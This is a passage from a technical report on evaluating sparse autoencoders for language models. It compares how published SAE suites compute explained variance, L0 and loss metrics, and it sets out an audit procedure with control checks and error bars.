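Marks then noticed that Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance, which would make the penalty stronger in later layers instead of weaker. A further commenter asked why the divisor in the code contained a square root. The three versions have different consequences when activations double in size, which also doubles the penalty:

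| Error term in the training loss | Growth of the error term | Relative strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | fourfold | halved |
| Squared error divided by variance | none | doubled |
| Squared error divided by the square root of variance | twofold | unchanged |

If the commenter read the code correctly, the norm had no effect on the balance, and something else caused the rise in L0. Bloom's figures support this. A weaker penalty should raise both L0 and FVE, but he noted that FVE falls as L0 rises in his table. Later activations must therefore be harder to reconstruct with few latents, whatever effect the penalty had.

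Bloom also lists the summed size of the active latents, and dividing it by L0 gives their average size. From layer 1 to layer 9, this average stays between 2.4 and 2.9, while the number of active latents rises from 15 to 71. The SAEs represented the larger activations almost entirely by activating more latents.

A TopK suite does not show this trend in L0, because the developer fixes $k$, so the added difficulty appears only in FVE. *DLM-Scope* (2026) shows how L0 and FVE are connected across the layers of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. SAEs on its shallow and middle layers reach a high FVE at a moderate L0, while those on deeper layers typically need a larger L0 to match them. Very sparse SAEs also tend to disturb the model's loss more in the deeper layers. One developer could therefore report an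 ordinary L0 and a poor FVE for a late layer, while another reports an ordinary FVE and a high L0 for the same layer.

### When large variance flatters FVE

Extra variance raises FVE only if the SAE reconstructs a larger share of it than of the rest. Suppose an SAE has an error of 20 at a layer with a variance of 100, so FVE is 80%. The next layer adds a variance of 900 along a single direction, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly. The error is still 20, but FVE is now $1 - 20/1{,}000$, or 98%.

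Massive activations can add variance of this kind within a single layer. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, the first token's norm rises abruptly at one layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations at the BOS token as the main reason middle-layer activations concentrate in a few directions.

This could explain the jump in SmolLM2. The unexplained share would fall from 6.0% at layer 10 to 1.1% at layer 11 if a new dominant direction held about 82% of the variance at layer 11, and the SAE there reconstructed that direction perfectly but still left 6.0% of the remaining variance unexplained. A share that large would be normal for the language models in which Delisle and Tan measured the first principal component. The SAE at layer 11 also stopped improving after 2,251 training steps, compared with 4,751 at layer 10, which would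 make sense if most of the variance were easy to learn. But this explanation is a guess, because the suite's developer published no variances or norms by layer.

The decline towards the last layer could have the same cause. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. An SAE that reconstructed this component perfectly and explained 80% of the remaining variance would have an FVE of about 98.7% at the two earlier layers and 82% at the last.

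### A larger model with a better FVE and a worse loss

Variance can also mislead a comparison between models at the same relative depth. For the research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, its author trained TopK SAEs at early, middle and late layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The middle layers are layer 3 of 6 and layer 12 of 24. With eight active latents, the results there were:

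| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Mean relative error | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| Increase in loss | 66% | 76.5% |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |

The SAE for the larger model has a nearly perfect FVE, but it makes larger relative errors and raises the loss by a larger percentage. Its squared error is 3.7 times as large, which FVE doesn't show because the variance is 18 times as large.

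If the relative errors are measured relative to the length of the activation, they show that the variance must be very unevenly distributed over tokens. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so a per-token, uncentred FVE could be at most $1 - 0.576^2$, or 67%, for the larger model and 74% for the smaller one. The pooled, uncentred FVE for the larger model is at least 96.1%. A gap of 29 points or more is possible only if the SAE has much smaller relative errors on tokens with large norms than on the others.

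The variance is also concentrated in few directions. The author measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. It equals $n$ if $n$ directions share the variance equally, and 1 if a single direction holds all of it. In Pythia-410M it drops from 112 at layer 4 to 2.0 at layer 5 and is 1.18 at layer 12. A ratio of 1.18 means that the top direction holds about 92% of the variance. At the middle layer of Pythia-70M, the ratio is 3.96 and the top direction holds between 26% and 50%.

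If both SAEs reconstruct the top direction perfectly, FVE outside that direction is about 51% for the larger model's SAE and between 61% and 74% for the smaller model's. The larger model's SAE would then reconstruct everything else less well, although its ordinary FVE is 15 points higher.

Massive activations would produce both patterns, but the author didn't test whether first tokens were responsible. Recomputing the figures without tokens of extreme norm would be a better test than dropping the first position, because Delisle and Tan found that masking that position left the dominant direction of Qwen-2.5-7B almost intact.

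The evidence that the larger model's loss really is worse is much weaker. It comes from one author with limited compute, who trained one SAE per setting and evaluated each on about 51,000 tokens. The 95% intervals for the two loss scores overlap widely. At the middle depth, the larger model had a higher FVE and a worse loss score at all six values of $k$ from 8 to 256, which is more persuasive than any single comparison. But when the author added Pythia-160M in a separate set of runs, the loss scores no longer worsened steadily with model size at $k = 32$ and above.

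The main problem is training length. Each SAE saw only 10 million tokens, and the larger ones had more latents that never fired, so they may have needed more training. When the author trained the SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, the order reversed, and loss rose 8.0% for the larger model and 10.2% for the smaller. With eight latents, the author retrained only the smaller model's SAE, on 50 million tokens. Its loss increase halved to 33%, while its FVE rose only from 0.807 to 0.863. The log is therefore good evidence that FVE can be high even when the loss increase is large, but weak evidence that larger models are harder for SAEs.

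The comparison of late layers is also flawed, as the author acknowledges, because layer 5 is the last block of Pythia-70M, while layer 20 of Pythia-410M has three more blocks after it. The last layer can behave very differently from the one before it, so matching layers by approximate depth isn't always enough.

### Choosing the best layer

The SmolLM2 figures show how much selection alone can achieve. Suppose a developer picks layers of that model at random, trains one SAE at each, and publishes only the highest FVE. Averaged over all possible choices of layers, the published figure would be:

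| Layers tried | Expected best FVE | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Reporting the best of three layers instead of trying only one nearly halves the apparent unexplained variance, and reporting the best of all 30 cuts it almost fivefold. The SAEs are the same in every row. Recomputing the figure at the published layer would confirm it, because it is correct for that layer.

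Reporting only the best layer raises the figure even when the layers are equally good. If ten layers all have a true FVE of 80%, and sampling noise adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten measurements will average 83.1%. Measuring the chosen SAE again on new text would give 80% on average. If the variation comes from randomness in training instead, the chosen SAE will still average 83.1% on new text, and only a new training run would bring the average back to 80%.

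Reporting a single middle layer is more common. *Gemma Scope* notes that earlier work on modern models had normally focused on the residual stream at one layer, and it names the cost of training a full suite as an obstacle to research. Fixing the layer in advance avoids the bias from picking the maximum, but the figure can still be unrepresentative. In SmolLM2, layer 15 is more than three points above the average of all layers, while in Bloom's suite for GPT-2 small, layer 6 is one point below the average.

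An average across layers, by contrast, can hide a few bad ones. If 25 layers have a delta loss of 0.05 and three have 0.50, the average is about 0.10, which is twice the figure for most layers and a fifth of the figure for the worst three. The average also doesn't estimate the delta loss from splicing in all the SAEs at once. One commenter on Bloom's post expected the errors to add up, possibly faster than linearly, and Bloom hadn't tested more than one SAE at a time.

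### Residual stream, MLP or attention output

The site can matter as much as the layer, and its effect also depends on the metric. In *Gemma Scope*, residual-stream SAEs have the highest delta loss, but unexplained variance is roughly comparable at all three sites, so reporting only FVE would hide the difference. The site also changes the ablated loss used to calculate loss recovered, which can give the SAE with the highest delta loss the best loss recovered score.

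More recent results contradict this order. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs at all three sites in every layer of the chat models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In both models, the attention SAEs increased the loss the most. In Qwen3-4B, they nevertheless had a high FVE, while MLP SAEs in the intermediate layers had a notably lower FVE but increased the loss less. Selecting a site by FVE in these layers would therefore favor attention over the MLP, while selecting by delta loss would favor the MLP.

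He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, so errors in them have a larger effect on the model. But that should also apply to Gemma 2, where the order was different. The hook points may partly explain the difference. *Gemma Scope* reads the outputs of the attention heads before the module's final linear transformation, while He and colleagues read them after it, so "attention output" refers to two different vectors. The two suites also differ in language model, training text and dictionary size.

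The effect of depth also differs between sites. In Qwen3-1.7B, residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually improved from layer 5 to the last layer. He et al. conjecture that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly. At the attention output of layer 2, the SAEs with about 65,000 latents also had an unusually low FVE.

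He and colleagues average over all layers to study sparsity, which hides the differences between layers. In these averages, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 has little effect on FVE but generally improves the delta loss. The average is useful for comparing the two L0 targets because both cover the same layers, but it would mislead a user about what to expect at layer 3.

### Curves across layers and sites

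*Gemma Scope* comes closer to full reporting by showing a curve instead of a single number for each layer and site. Its main text compares fidelity and sparsity at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. An appendix gives curves for roughly evenly spaced layers in both models, at all three sites. Readers can therefore compare two layers at the same L0 instead of at whatever L0 each layer reaches under a common setting.

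The developers also scaled the activations at each layer and site by a constant to give them a mean squared norm of one, so that a given penalty coefficient had a similar strength everywhere. This avoids the ambiguity in Bloom's suite, where it is unclear how much of the trend in L0 comes from the norm.

They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout both models, with no jump like the one in SmolLM2. Excluding special tokens from both training and evaluation may have helped, since the dominant direction in Gemma 2 2B comes mainly from the BOS token.

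Even this suite covers only a few layers for some models and SAE widths. For Gemma 2 27B, the developers trained SAEs only on the residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34. For the two smaller models, the widest SAEs, with about a million latents, cover at most three layers in each model. In 9B, they cover only the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31, so a figure from one of them describes a layer the developers selected, even though the suite as a whole covers every layer.

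## Which conventions did the main published suites use?

Of the main published SAE suites, only Google's two use the same conventions for their headline metrics. The others differ in the variance formula, the loss metric, the evaluation length or the treatment of special tokens. The descriptions of three of the five suites compared below also omit some of these settings.

### The settings side by side

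The table covers SAEBench, Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 SAEs, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. *Llama Scope* includes SAEs for every layer of the model, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. "Not stated" means that a document doesn't give the setting where it describes its metrics.

| Convention | SAEBench | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | GPT-4 SAEs |
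|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance formula | Not stated | Pooled, centred | Pooled, centred | Uncentred; averaging not stated | Pooled, centred, on unit vectors |
| Loss metric | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Delta loss | Delta loss | Delta loss | Delta loss, KL divergence, pretraining compute; loss recovered (zero ablation) in a footnote |
| Special tokens | Start, end and padding left out | Start, end and padding left out | Start, end and padding left out | Start and end left out of training; evaluation not stated | First tokens weigh less after rescaling |
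| Normalization in training | One constant | One constant | One constant | One constant | Each token separately |
| Evaluation length (tokens) | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 | Not stated | 64 |
| Evaluation text | OpenWebText | Same kind as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Same kind as Gemma 3's pretraining text | Held-out SlimPajama | Not stated |
| Sample | 3,200 sequences for loss, 32,000 for sparsity | 2,048 sequences | 2,048 sequences | 50 million tokens | Not stated |
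| Layers with SAEs | One in each of two models | All in the 2B and 9B models, three in 27B | All in five models | All 32 | One, five sixths of the way through |

The table has six gaps: three for Llama Scope, two for the GPT-4 SAEs and one for SAEBench. On the benchmark's web page, Karvonen and colleagues describe explained variance only as how much of the variability in the data the model captures. Heimersheim found the formula in the code, which uses the per-token form. The Llama Scope formula applies to a single activation, so it doesn't show whether the developers divided before or after averaging over tokens. The missing evaluation length for Llama Scope is probably 1,024 tokens, because the developers cut their training documents to that length.

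*Gemma Scope* leaves special tokens out "when aggregating the results", but it doesn't specify whether the BOS position received a reconstruction or kept its original activation during the spliced run. It probably kept the original, since these SAEs never saw BOS in training and a bad reconstruction there would have raised the loss at later tokens.

Google evaluated the Gemma Scope SAEs on text from its own pretraining mixture, which, unlike SlimPajama and OpenWebText, is not public. The weights are open, but anyone who recomputes the metrics has to use different text and will probably get slightly different figures, even if every other setting matches.

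The difference in numerical precision, by contrast, seems harmless. Gemma Scope trained its SAEs with 32-bit numbers, and Llama Scope used a 16-bit format. When Gemma Scope ran both its SAEs and the language model in that 16-bit format, the curves of delta loss against L0 hardly changed.

Google's second suite reports its settings completely but gives less detailed results. McDougall and colleagues introduce a chart as showing sparsity and fidelity for the middle of each Gemma 3 model, but according to its caption, it covers only residual-stream SAEs for the 1B model. They also repeat the earlier finding that delta loss is higher in the residual stream than at the other two sites, which a chart of one site can't show. The suite has SAEs with target L0 values of 10 and 100 at every layer, but targets of 50 and 150 are available at only four chosen layers per model, so readers can't use it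 to compare all layers at an L0 of about 50.

### What SAEBench's settings make comparable

SAEBench measures loss recovered on 3,200 OpenWebText sequences of 128 tokens (409,600 tokens) and sparsity on 32,000 sequences (about 4.1 million tokens). The larger sample matters little for L0, which is an average over all tokens, but it matters a lot for counting latents that never fire. A latent that fires independently on one token in a million has a 66% chance of never firing in the smaller sample and a 2% chance in the larger one.

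Karvonen and colleagues exclude BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from the benchmark because some existing SAEs, including Gemma Scope, were not trained on them. If these tokens were included, a Gemma Scope SAE could score far below an SAE trained on all tokens, even if the two were equally good on ordinary text. The short sequences also make the comparison fairer between SAEs trained on sequences of different lengths, because 128 tokens is within the range that most of them saw in training. Short sequences also keep the benchmark fast, with the core metrics taking about nine minutes for a 16,000-latent SAE on a single consumer graphics card.

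These settings work well for ranking SAEs from different developers at the same hook point, but less well for predicting how an SAE will behave in use. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs fail on longer text, and a test at 128 tokens would not detect this. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 1,024-token sequences, so the core metrics do not test seven eighths of the positions in those sequences.

Llama Scope tested longer text using 166 documents from a long-input benchmark, each cut to 8,192 tokens. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the squared error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. This is far milder than the failure in GPT-2, but the test changed the source of the text as well as its length. The squared error is also not divided by the variance, so part of the increase could come from larger activations. Comparing early and late positions within the same long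 documents would have removed the difference in source.

The masking rule removes most of the outlier effect in one of SAEBench's two language models, Gemma 2 2B, but not in Pythia models, where Delisle and Tan also found outliers at ordinary tokens. SAEBench's variance figures for Pythia-160M therefore probably still depend heavily on how well the SAEs reconstruct outliers.

Masking also prevents accurate reconstruction of BOS from improving an SAE's scores. That is reasonable for a researcher who studies words in running text, but not for one who wants to replace the activation at every position.

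The benchmark's web page also gives the range of loss recovered as 0 to 1, but the formula can produce scores outside that range, as it does in the Gated SAE paper. The site has two sets of results, from December 2024 and January 2025. For the second set, the developers changed how they trained ReLU SAEs and replaced Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M. The results for "feature absorption", a fault in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs, also changed. ReLU SAEs showed less of it in the first set but the most in the second. A citation of a SAEBench result should therefore name the release as well as the metric.

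### What "evaluated with SAELens" leaves open

SAELens is a library, so its name alone doesn't identify a complete set of conventions. The version also matters, because release 6.14.2, from October 2025, aligned the defaults of the evaluation function with those of the command-line tool.

The release removed that difference for later users, but it didn't change figures already published. "Evaluated with SAELens defaults" is precise for an older figure only if the developer also gives the version and says which of the two tools produced it. The version is still necessary for newer figures because defaults can change again.

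### The same SAEs under two sets of conventions

Google published metrics for the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated them in SAEBench. The Neuronpedia page mentioned earlier, for one of these SAEs, lists samples of 409,600 and 4,096,000 tokens. These are exactly 3,200 and 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens, so the page's metrics probably come from the SAEBench procedure.

A reader could easily place that page next to Google's paper and treat any difference as an error. The weights and the language model are the same, but five rows of the table still separate the two sets of figures:

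1. The evaluation text changes from Google's pretraining mixture to OpenWebText. The SAEs trained on Google's mixture, so this change will tend to hurt them.
2. The length falls from 1,024 tokens to 128. This should help slightly, because *Gemma Scope* found lower errors on the first few tokens of a sequence.
3. The variance formula changes from pooled to per-token, if SAEBench still used the code that Heimersheim examined. This can raise or lower the figure, depending on which tokens have the largest relative errors.
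4. The loss metric changes from delta loss to loss recovered, which needs the loss under zero ablation as a third number.
5. The sample shrinks from about 2.1 million tokens to 409,600 for the loss metric and grows to about 4.1 million for L0 and variance explained. This changes the sampling noise but shouldn't push the figures in a consistent direction.

The effects partly offset each other, so variance figures can be similar even when the conventions differ. To measure how much each row contributes, an evaluator has to change one at a time. The formula is the easiest to isolate because recalculating with a different one takes only stored activations and reconstructions, not a new run of the language model.

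### Comparing Llama Scope with Gemma Scope

Llama Scope and Gemma Scope seem easy to compare. Both cover every layer of a model with 8 or 9 billion parameters, include SAEs with about 131,000 latents, and report delta loss and a form of variance explained. As an invented example, suppose each suite had a middle-layer residual-stream SAE with an L0 of 50 and a variance explained of 90%.

The first obstacle to comparing the variance explained figures is that Google's uses the mean activation as its baseline, while Llama Scope's uses zero. If the squared mean were 43% of the variance, the ratio inferred from Heimersheim's logs for one layer of Pythia-70M, centring would raise Llama Scope's unexplained share from 10% to 14.3%. Its variance explained would then be about 86%, compared with Google's 90%.

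That conversion is valid only if Llama Scope pooled its errors over tokens. If it averaged per-token ratios, the published figure can't be converted without the individual activations, and the result could be higher or lower. The weights are public, so an outsider can do this calculation.

Llama Scope probably excluded the BOS token from its evaluation, because its SAEs were not trained on it, but the paper confirms the exclusion only for training. Including BOS would greatly change the denominator of variance explained. Delisle and Tan found that most of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B comes from the first position when BOS is counted.

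L0 is easier to match across suites. Llama Scope trained its SAEs with exactly 50 active latents per token, then switched to a fixed threshold meant to keep the average at 50. Google trained several SAEs per hook point with different penalties and measured L0 afterwards. A reader can estimate the fidelity of Google's SAEs at an L0 of 50 by interpolating between them.

The published figures don't allow a comparison of the suites on the same text. Each suite uses text like its own training data, so neither is disadvantaged by unfamiliar text, but one corpus may be easier than the other. The choice of text and model can greatly affect delta loss. One Llama Scope SAE at layer 15 added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's loss on conversations. He et al. caution that this doesn't mean the SAE is better suited to chat models, because the conversations may be less sensitive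 to errors in the activations.

Delta loss also depends on how each model splits text into tokens. If tokens averaged 4.5 characters in one model and 4 in the other, a delta loss of 0.16 per token would be 0.036 per character in the first and 0.040 in the second. Dividing by text length instead of token count removes this difference. But the language models still differ, so even with every convention matched, a higher score could mean that one model's activations are easier to reconstruct rather than that its developers trained better SAEs.

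The best-performing site also differs between the two papers. Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on L0, variance explained and delta loss, whereas Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs had the highest delta loss. Not subtracting the mean could favor the residual stream in Llama Scope's variance figures if the mean is relatively large there, but centring has no effect on delta loss. Gemma Scope uses attention outputs from before the module's final linear transformation, while Llama Scope uses the output of the whole module. That may explain part of the difference in the attention results, but it doesn't explain why the MLP results also differ.

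### What outsiders can learn about GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

An unstated convention is harder to work around for closed models because outsiders can't collect the activations. Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 SAE, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. They reported that 7% of its latents were dead, meaning that they had not fired in 10 million tokens.

The SAE's delta loss can't be calculated from its loss recovered of 98.2% without knowing how much zero ablation raised GPT-4's loss. If zero ablation raised it by 7, the SAE would have raised it by about 0.13, and if by 20, the SAE would have raised it by 0.36. The footnote with the score gives neither the increase from zero ablation nor the increase from the SAE. The comparison with a model trained on 10% of GPT-4's compute is more informative about the damage, but converting it to a delta loss requires the scaling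 curve for the GPT-4 series.

Variance explained is also difficult to infer for this SAE. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results gives 70% for 16 million latents at $k = 32$ and 77% at $k = 128$. But the formula describes SAEs trained until they stopped improving, and the team didn't have enough compute to train the largest one that far. Its variance explained is therefore probably lower than the formula gives at the same $k$.

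An outsider also has to guess where the reconstruction entered the model and at what scale. The main text describes replacing the residual stream, but according to an appendix, the SAEs were trained, unless otherwise noted, on activations taken directly after layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it enters the next module. Putting a reconstruction into the residual stream affects all later layers, so it would do more damage than putting it only into the input of the next attention module. The paper remarks that zeroing the residual stream causes a very high loss, which suggests that the reconstruction went into the residual stream, but it is still unclear how the team restored the original norm.

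Gao and colleagues state that they evaluated on sequences of only 64 tokens, and they list this as a limitation because GPT-4's most interesting behavior may not appear in so short a text. Their metrics therefore don't measure how well the SAE works on a long document or conversation. OpenAI did release its code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, so outsiders can test guesses about the conventions on those SAEs, although the results may not carry over to GPT-4.

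Outsiders can test even less for Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model from the AI company Anthropic. He et al. list three ReLU SAEs for it, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, all trained on the residual stream at the middle layer. They mark the training text and the ratio of latents to activation dimensions as proprietary. Without that ratio, a reader can't tell how close a given L0 is to the activation dimension, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

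The total number of latents can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE has about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's despite having about half as many in total.

A reader comparing a variance figure for Claude 3 Sonnet with one for GPT-4 would need to know whether both formulas subtract the mean, which tokens each figure includes, and whether the error is computed on raw activations or unit vectors. OpenAI's figures are for unit vectors at a late layer, so they would not be directly comparable with a figure for raw activations at Claude's middle layer, even if both developers called the metric variance explained.

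## What must an auditor fix before recomputing the numbers?

Before recomputing a developer's figures, an auditor should copy every setting the SAE needs to work as trained, write down a choice for each remaining setting, and decide how large a gap will count as disagreement. The same weights can give very different results under different settings. Delisle and Tan evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M in six ways, changing only the context length and which tokens they counted. FVE was 97.6% on 128-token sequences with every token counted, and 87.8% on 2,049-token sequences with the markers between documents excluded from the count.

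### Settings to copy and settings to choose

An auditor has to copy the developer's value for a setting if changing it would mean testing something other than the developer's SAE. For example, if the auditor uses the wrong scaling constant, a poor score could be due to that mistake alone. An auditor can choose the value if people who use the SAE might reasonably want a different one from the developer's. Context length is one such setting, because an SAE that fails on long text in the audit will also fail for users who run it on long text.

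The auditor should copy these settings:

| Setting | Value to fix | Why | Metric it moves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and tokenizer | Exact checkpoint and tokenizer version | The SAE fits the activations of one model | L0 and delta loss |
| Hook point | Layer, site, and place relative to any normalization or final linear step | One label can refer to different vectors | FVE |
| Scaling and centring | The developer's constants, applied in the same order | Biases and thresholds are valid at only one scale | L0 |
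| Encoder rule | Released thresholds or $k$, and whether to subtract the decoder bias first | A different rule activates different latents | L0 |
| BOS and chat template | Same start token and turn markers as in training | They affect activations at later positions | FVE and delta loss |
| Numerical precision | Same number format for the SAE and the model | Rounding can move a latent across its threshold | Usually none by much |

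The first row matters even for closely related models. In the transfer tests by Kissane and colleagues, an SAE trained on the chat version of the original Gemma 2B had an L0 of 60 on that version but 6,928 on the base version, where it raised the loss from 2.11 to 98.30.

The right values for the other settings depend on what the audit is for. The table below is for an imagined audit of an SAE that a developer wants to use on a chat assistant:

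| Setting | Value to fix | Why | Metric it moves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 400 web documents and 400 conversations sampled from the model, reported separately | Users will study conversations, and web text allows comparison with the developer | FVE and L0 |
| Context length | The training length and 2,048 tokens | SAEs can fail beyond their training length | Delta loss |
| Layers | All layers, or several drawn at random | Nobody can select the best one | FVE |
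| Tokens counted | All except padding and special tokens, found by token ID; a second result with BOS | A few outliers can dominate the total | Pooled FVE |
| Positions replaced | All counted positions, in both the spliced and the ablated run | A bad BOS reconstruction harms later predictions | Delta loss |
| Variance formula | Pooled and centred, on raw activations, with the mean taken over the counted tokens | Several formulas share the name | FVE |
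| Loss metric | Delta loss, then loss recovered with mean ablation, with every loss published | Readers can convert to another baseline | Loss recovered |

The specification should include the variance formula instead of just a library name. It must also identify the activations the formula uses, because "pooled and centred" can describe a calculation on either raw or normalized activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan compared the unexplained share outside the dominant direction with the ordinary unexplained share. The first was 10.9 times the second on raw activations, but 1.03 times the second on the normalized activations that the SAE receives.

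### What the developer has to supply

An auditor can carry out this plan only with the following material:

1. The SAE's weights, with its thresholds, scaling constants and any mean to subtract.
2. The language model checkpoint, tokenizer and chat template, or access to a system that runs them.
3. A configuration file with the hook point, context length, number format, normalization method and use of BOS.
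4. The evaluation code, the version of every library, and the exact command that produced the reported figures.
5. The evaluation text as token IDs, with a mask that marks the counted positions.
6. Unrounded totals for each document: the number of tokens, the summed squared error, the summed squared distance from the mean, the number of active latents, and the original, spliced and ablated losses.
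7. Stored activations, latents and reconstructions for a few sequences.

SAE Bench keeps the settings for each evaluation in a separate configuration file, so developers should supply the files they used. The package can evaluate any SAE that provides an encode function, a decode function and a few configuration values, so an auditor doesn't need the training code.

Rounding loss recovered to a whole percent can hide large differences in delta loss. If zero ablation raises the loss by 8, a reported 98% is compatible with any delta loss from 0.12 to 0.20.

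Marks, Heimersheim, and Delisle and Tan could check published SAEs because they could run the language models themselves. With a closed model, the auditor needs permission to read and replace activations, or has to send code for the developer to run. If the developer runs the code, the auditor should send several unlabeled SAEs, including some with known scores, such as one that always outputs the mean activation. A wrong score for one of these would show that the code did not run as written.

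### Control checks

Errors in the code for splicing and averaging can look like defects of an SAE. The auditor can detect many of them by using inputs for which the correct answer is known:

| Input | Correct result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation, rescaled and converted back | Spliced loss equals original loss | Missing conversion, or reading and writing at different places |
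| The mean activation at every token | FVE of 0 | Uncentred formula, or a mean from other tokens |
| The mean activation plus a fixed vector | Negative FVE | Residual-variance formula |
| Zeros at every replaced position | Loss recovered of 0 under zero ablation | The two runs replace different positions |
| Any text, with a TopK SAE | L0 of at most $k$ | Counting error |
| Any text, with the decoder directions shuffled | Unchanged L0, much lower FVE | The code uses stored results from another SAE |

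Marks suggested the first check to Bloom during their dispute about GPT-2 small. It should have returned the model's original loss, about 3.3. The check can't detect the error if the auditor reads and writes activations at the same wrong hook point, because putting an activation back where it came from never changes the loss. To detect that error, the auditor has to compare activations with the ones the developer stored.

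The check with zeros reveals when the spliced and ablated runs treat BOS differently, which is otherwise easy to miss. In the earlier BOS example, the original loss was 3.3, and zero ablation raised it to 10 when BOS was ablated too and to 8 when BOS was left intact. If the spliced run leaves BOS intact but the ablated run zeroes it, an output of zeros scores $1 - 4.7/6.7$, or 30%, when it should score 0%.

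Delisle and Tan's original code counted active latents over 106,496 tokens but divided by 100,000, which inflated L0 by 6.5%. They corrected the affected values. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ would have revealed the error, because its L0 would have come out as 68.

The shuffled decoder comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which used it to test other SAE metrics on artificial data. The paper also included SAEs with random weights, including one with thresholds adjusted to give a normal L0, and a perfect SAE built from the true features. An auditor can run such checks on an SAE other than the one under audit, and so fix the code before seeing any of the audit's results.

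An auditor can also repeat a run as a simple check. Karvonen and colleagues require every SAEBench metric to be deterministic. FVE, L0 and delta loss involve no random choices once the tokens are fixed, so two runs should differ only by rounding.

### The order of the runs

1. Sign and date the specification, including the tolerances.
2. Run the control checks and repair the code.
3. Reproduce the reported figures under the developer's conventions, first with the developer's code and then with the auditor's.
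4. Run the auditor's specification.
5. Move from the developer's conventions to the auditor's by changing one at a time, in an order fixed in advance.

If the auditor skips the third step, a low score in the fourth could come from a bug, a reporting error or a change of convention. Using both sets of code helps to separate these causes. If only the developer's code reproduces the figure, the auditor can find where the two programs differ by running both on the same few sequences and comparing the token IDs, activations, latents, reconstructions and losses in that order. The problem lies at or just before the first stage where the results differ.

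The last step shows how much each convention contributes, but the answer can depend on the order. In Delisle and Tan's measurements on Pythia-160M, FVE depended on both length and the first position:

| Context length | All tokens | Without first position |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| 512 | 93.7% | 91.4% |

The longer context lowers FVE by 3.9 points when the first position is included and by 4.5 points when it is excluded. Neither figure is the true effect of length, so an auditor who reports only one should state the other settings used. If there are only a few conventions, running every combination is better.

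### Sampling error

A figure from a limited sample only estimates the value for all text of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the uncertainty for language model benchmarks, where questions often come in related groups. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading benchmark, accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

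Tokens from one document are related in the same way, so an auditor should treat each document as a group. If $s_{i,c}$ is the value at token $i$ of document $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $n$ tokens, Miller's formula can be written as

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a document before squaring, so a document in which most tokens deviate in the same direction contributes a lot. Even weak correlations matter when documents are long. Suppose a sample has 400 documents of 1,024 tokens, and any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the average is then $1 + 1{,}023 \times 0.01 \approx 11.2$ times what it would be if the tokens were independent, so the 409,600 tokens give only as much precision as about 36,500 independent ones. Adding documents therefore improves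 precision more than lengthening the existing ones.

For delta loss, $s_{i,c}$ is the difference between the spliced and original losses at the same token. Pairing the losses this way removes most of the variation that comes from some documents being easier to predict than others. If the average loss per document has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both runs, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. With 400 documents of equal length, the standard error of delta loss is 0.0035. Measuring the two losses on separate sets of 400 documents would give 0.035, ten times as much.

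FVE is a ratio, so the auditor can't apply the formula to it directly. A good approximation uses

$$s_{i,c} = \frac{\|r_{i,c}\|^2 - \text{FVU}\cdot\|x_{i,c} - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2},$$

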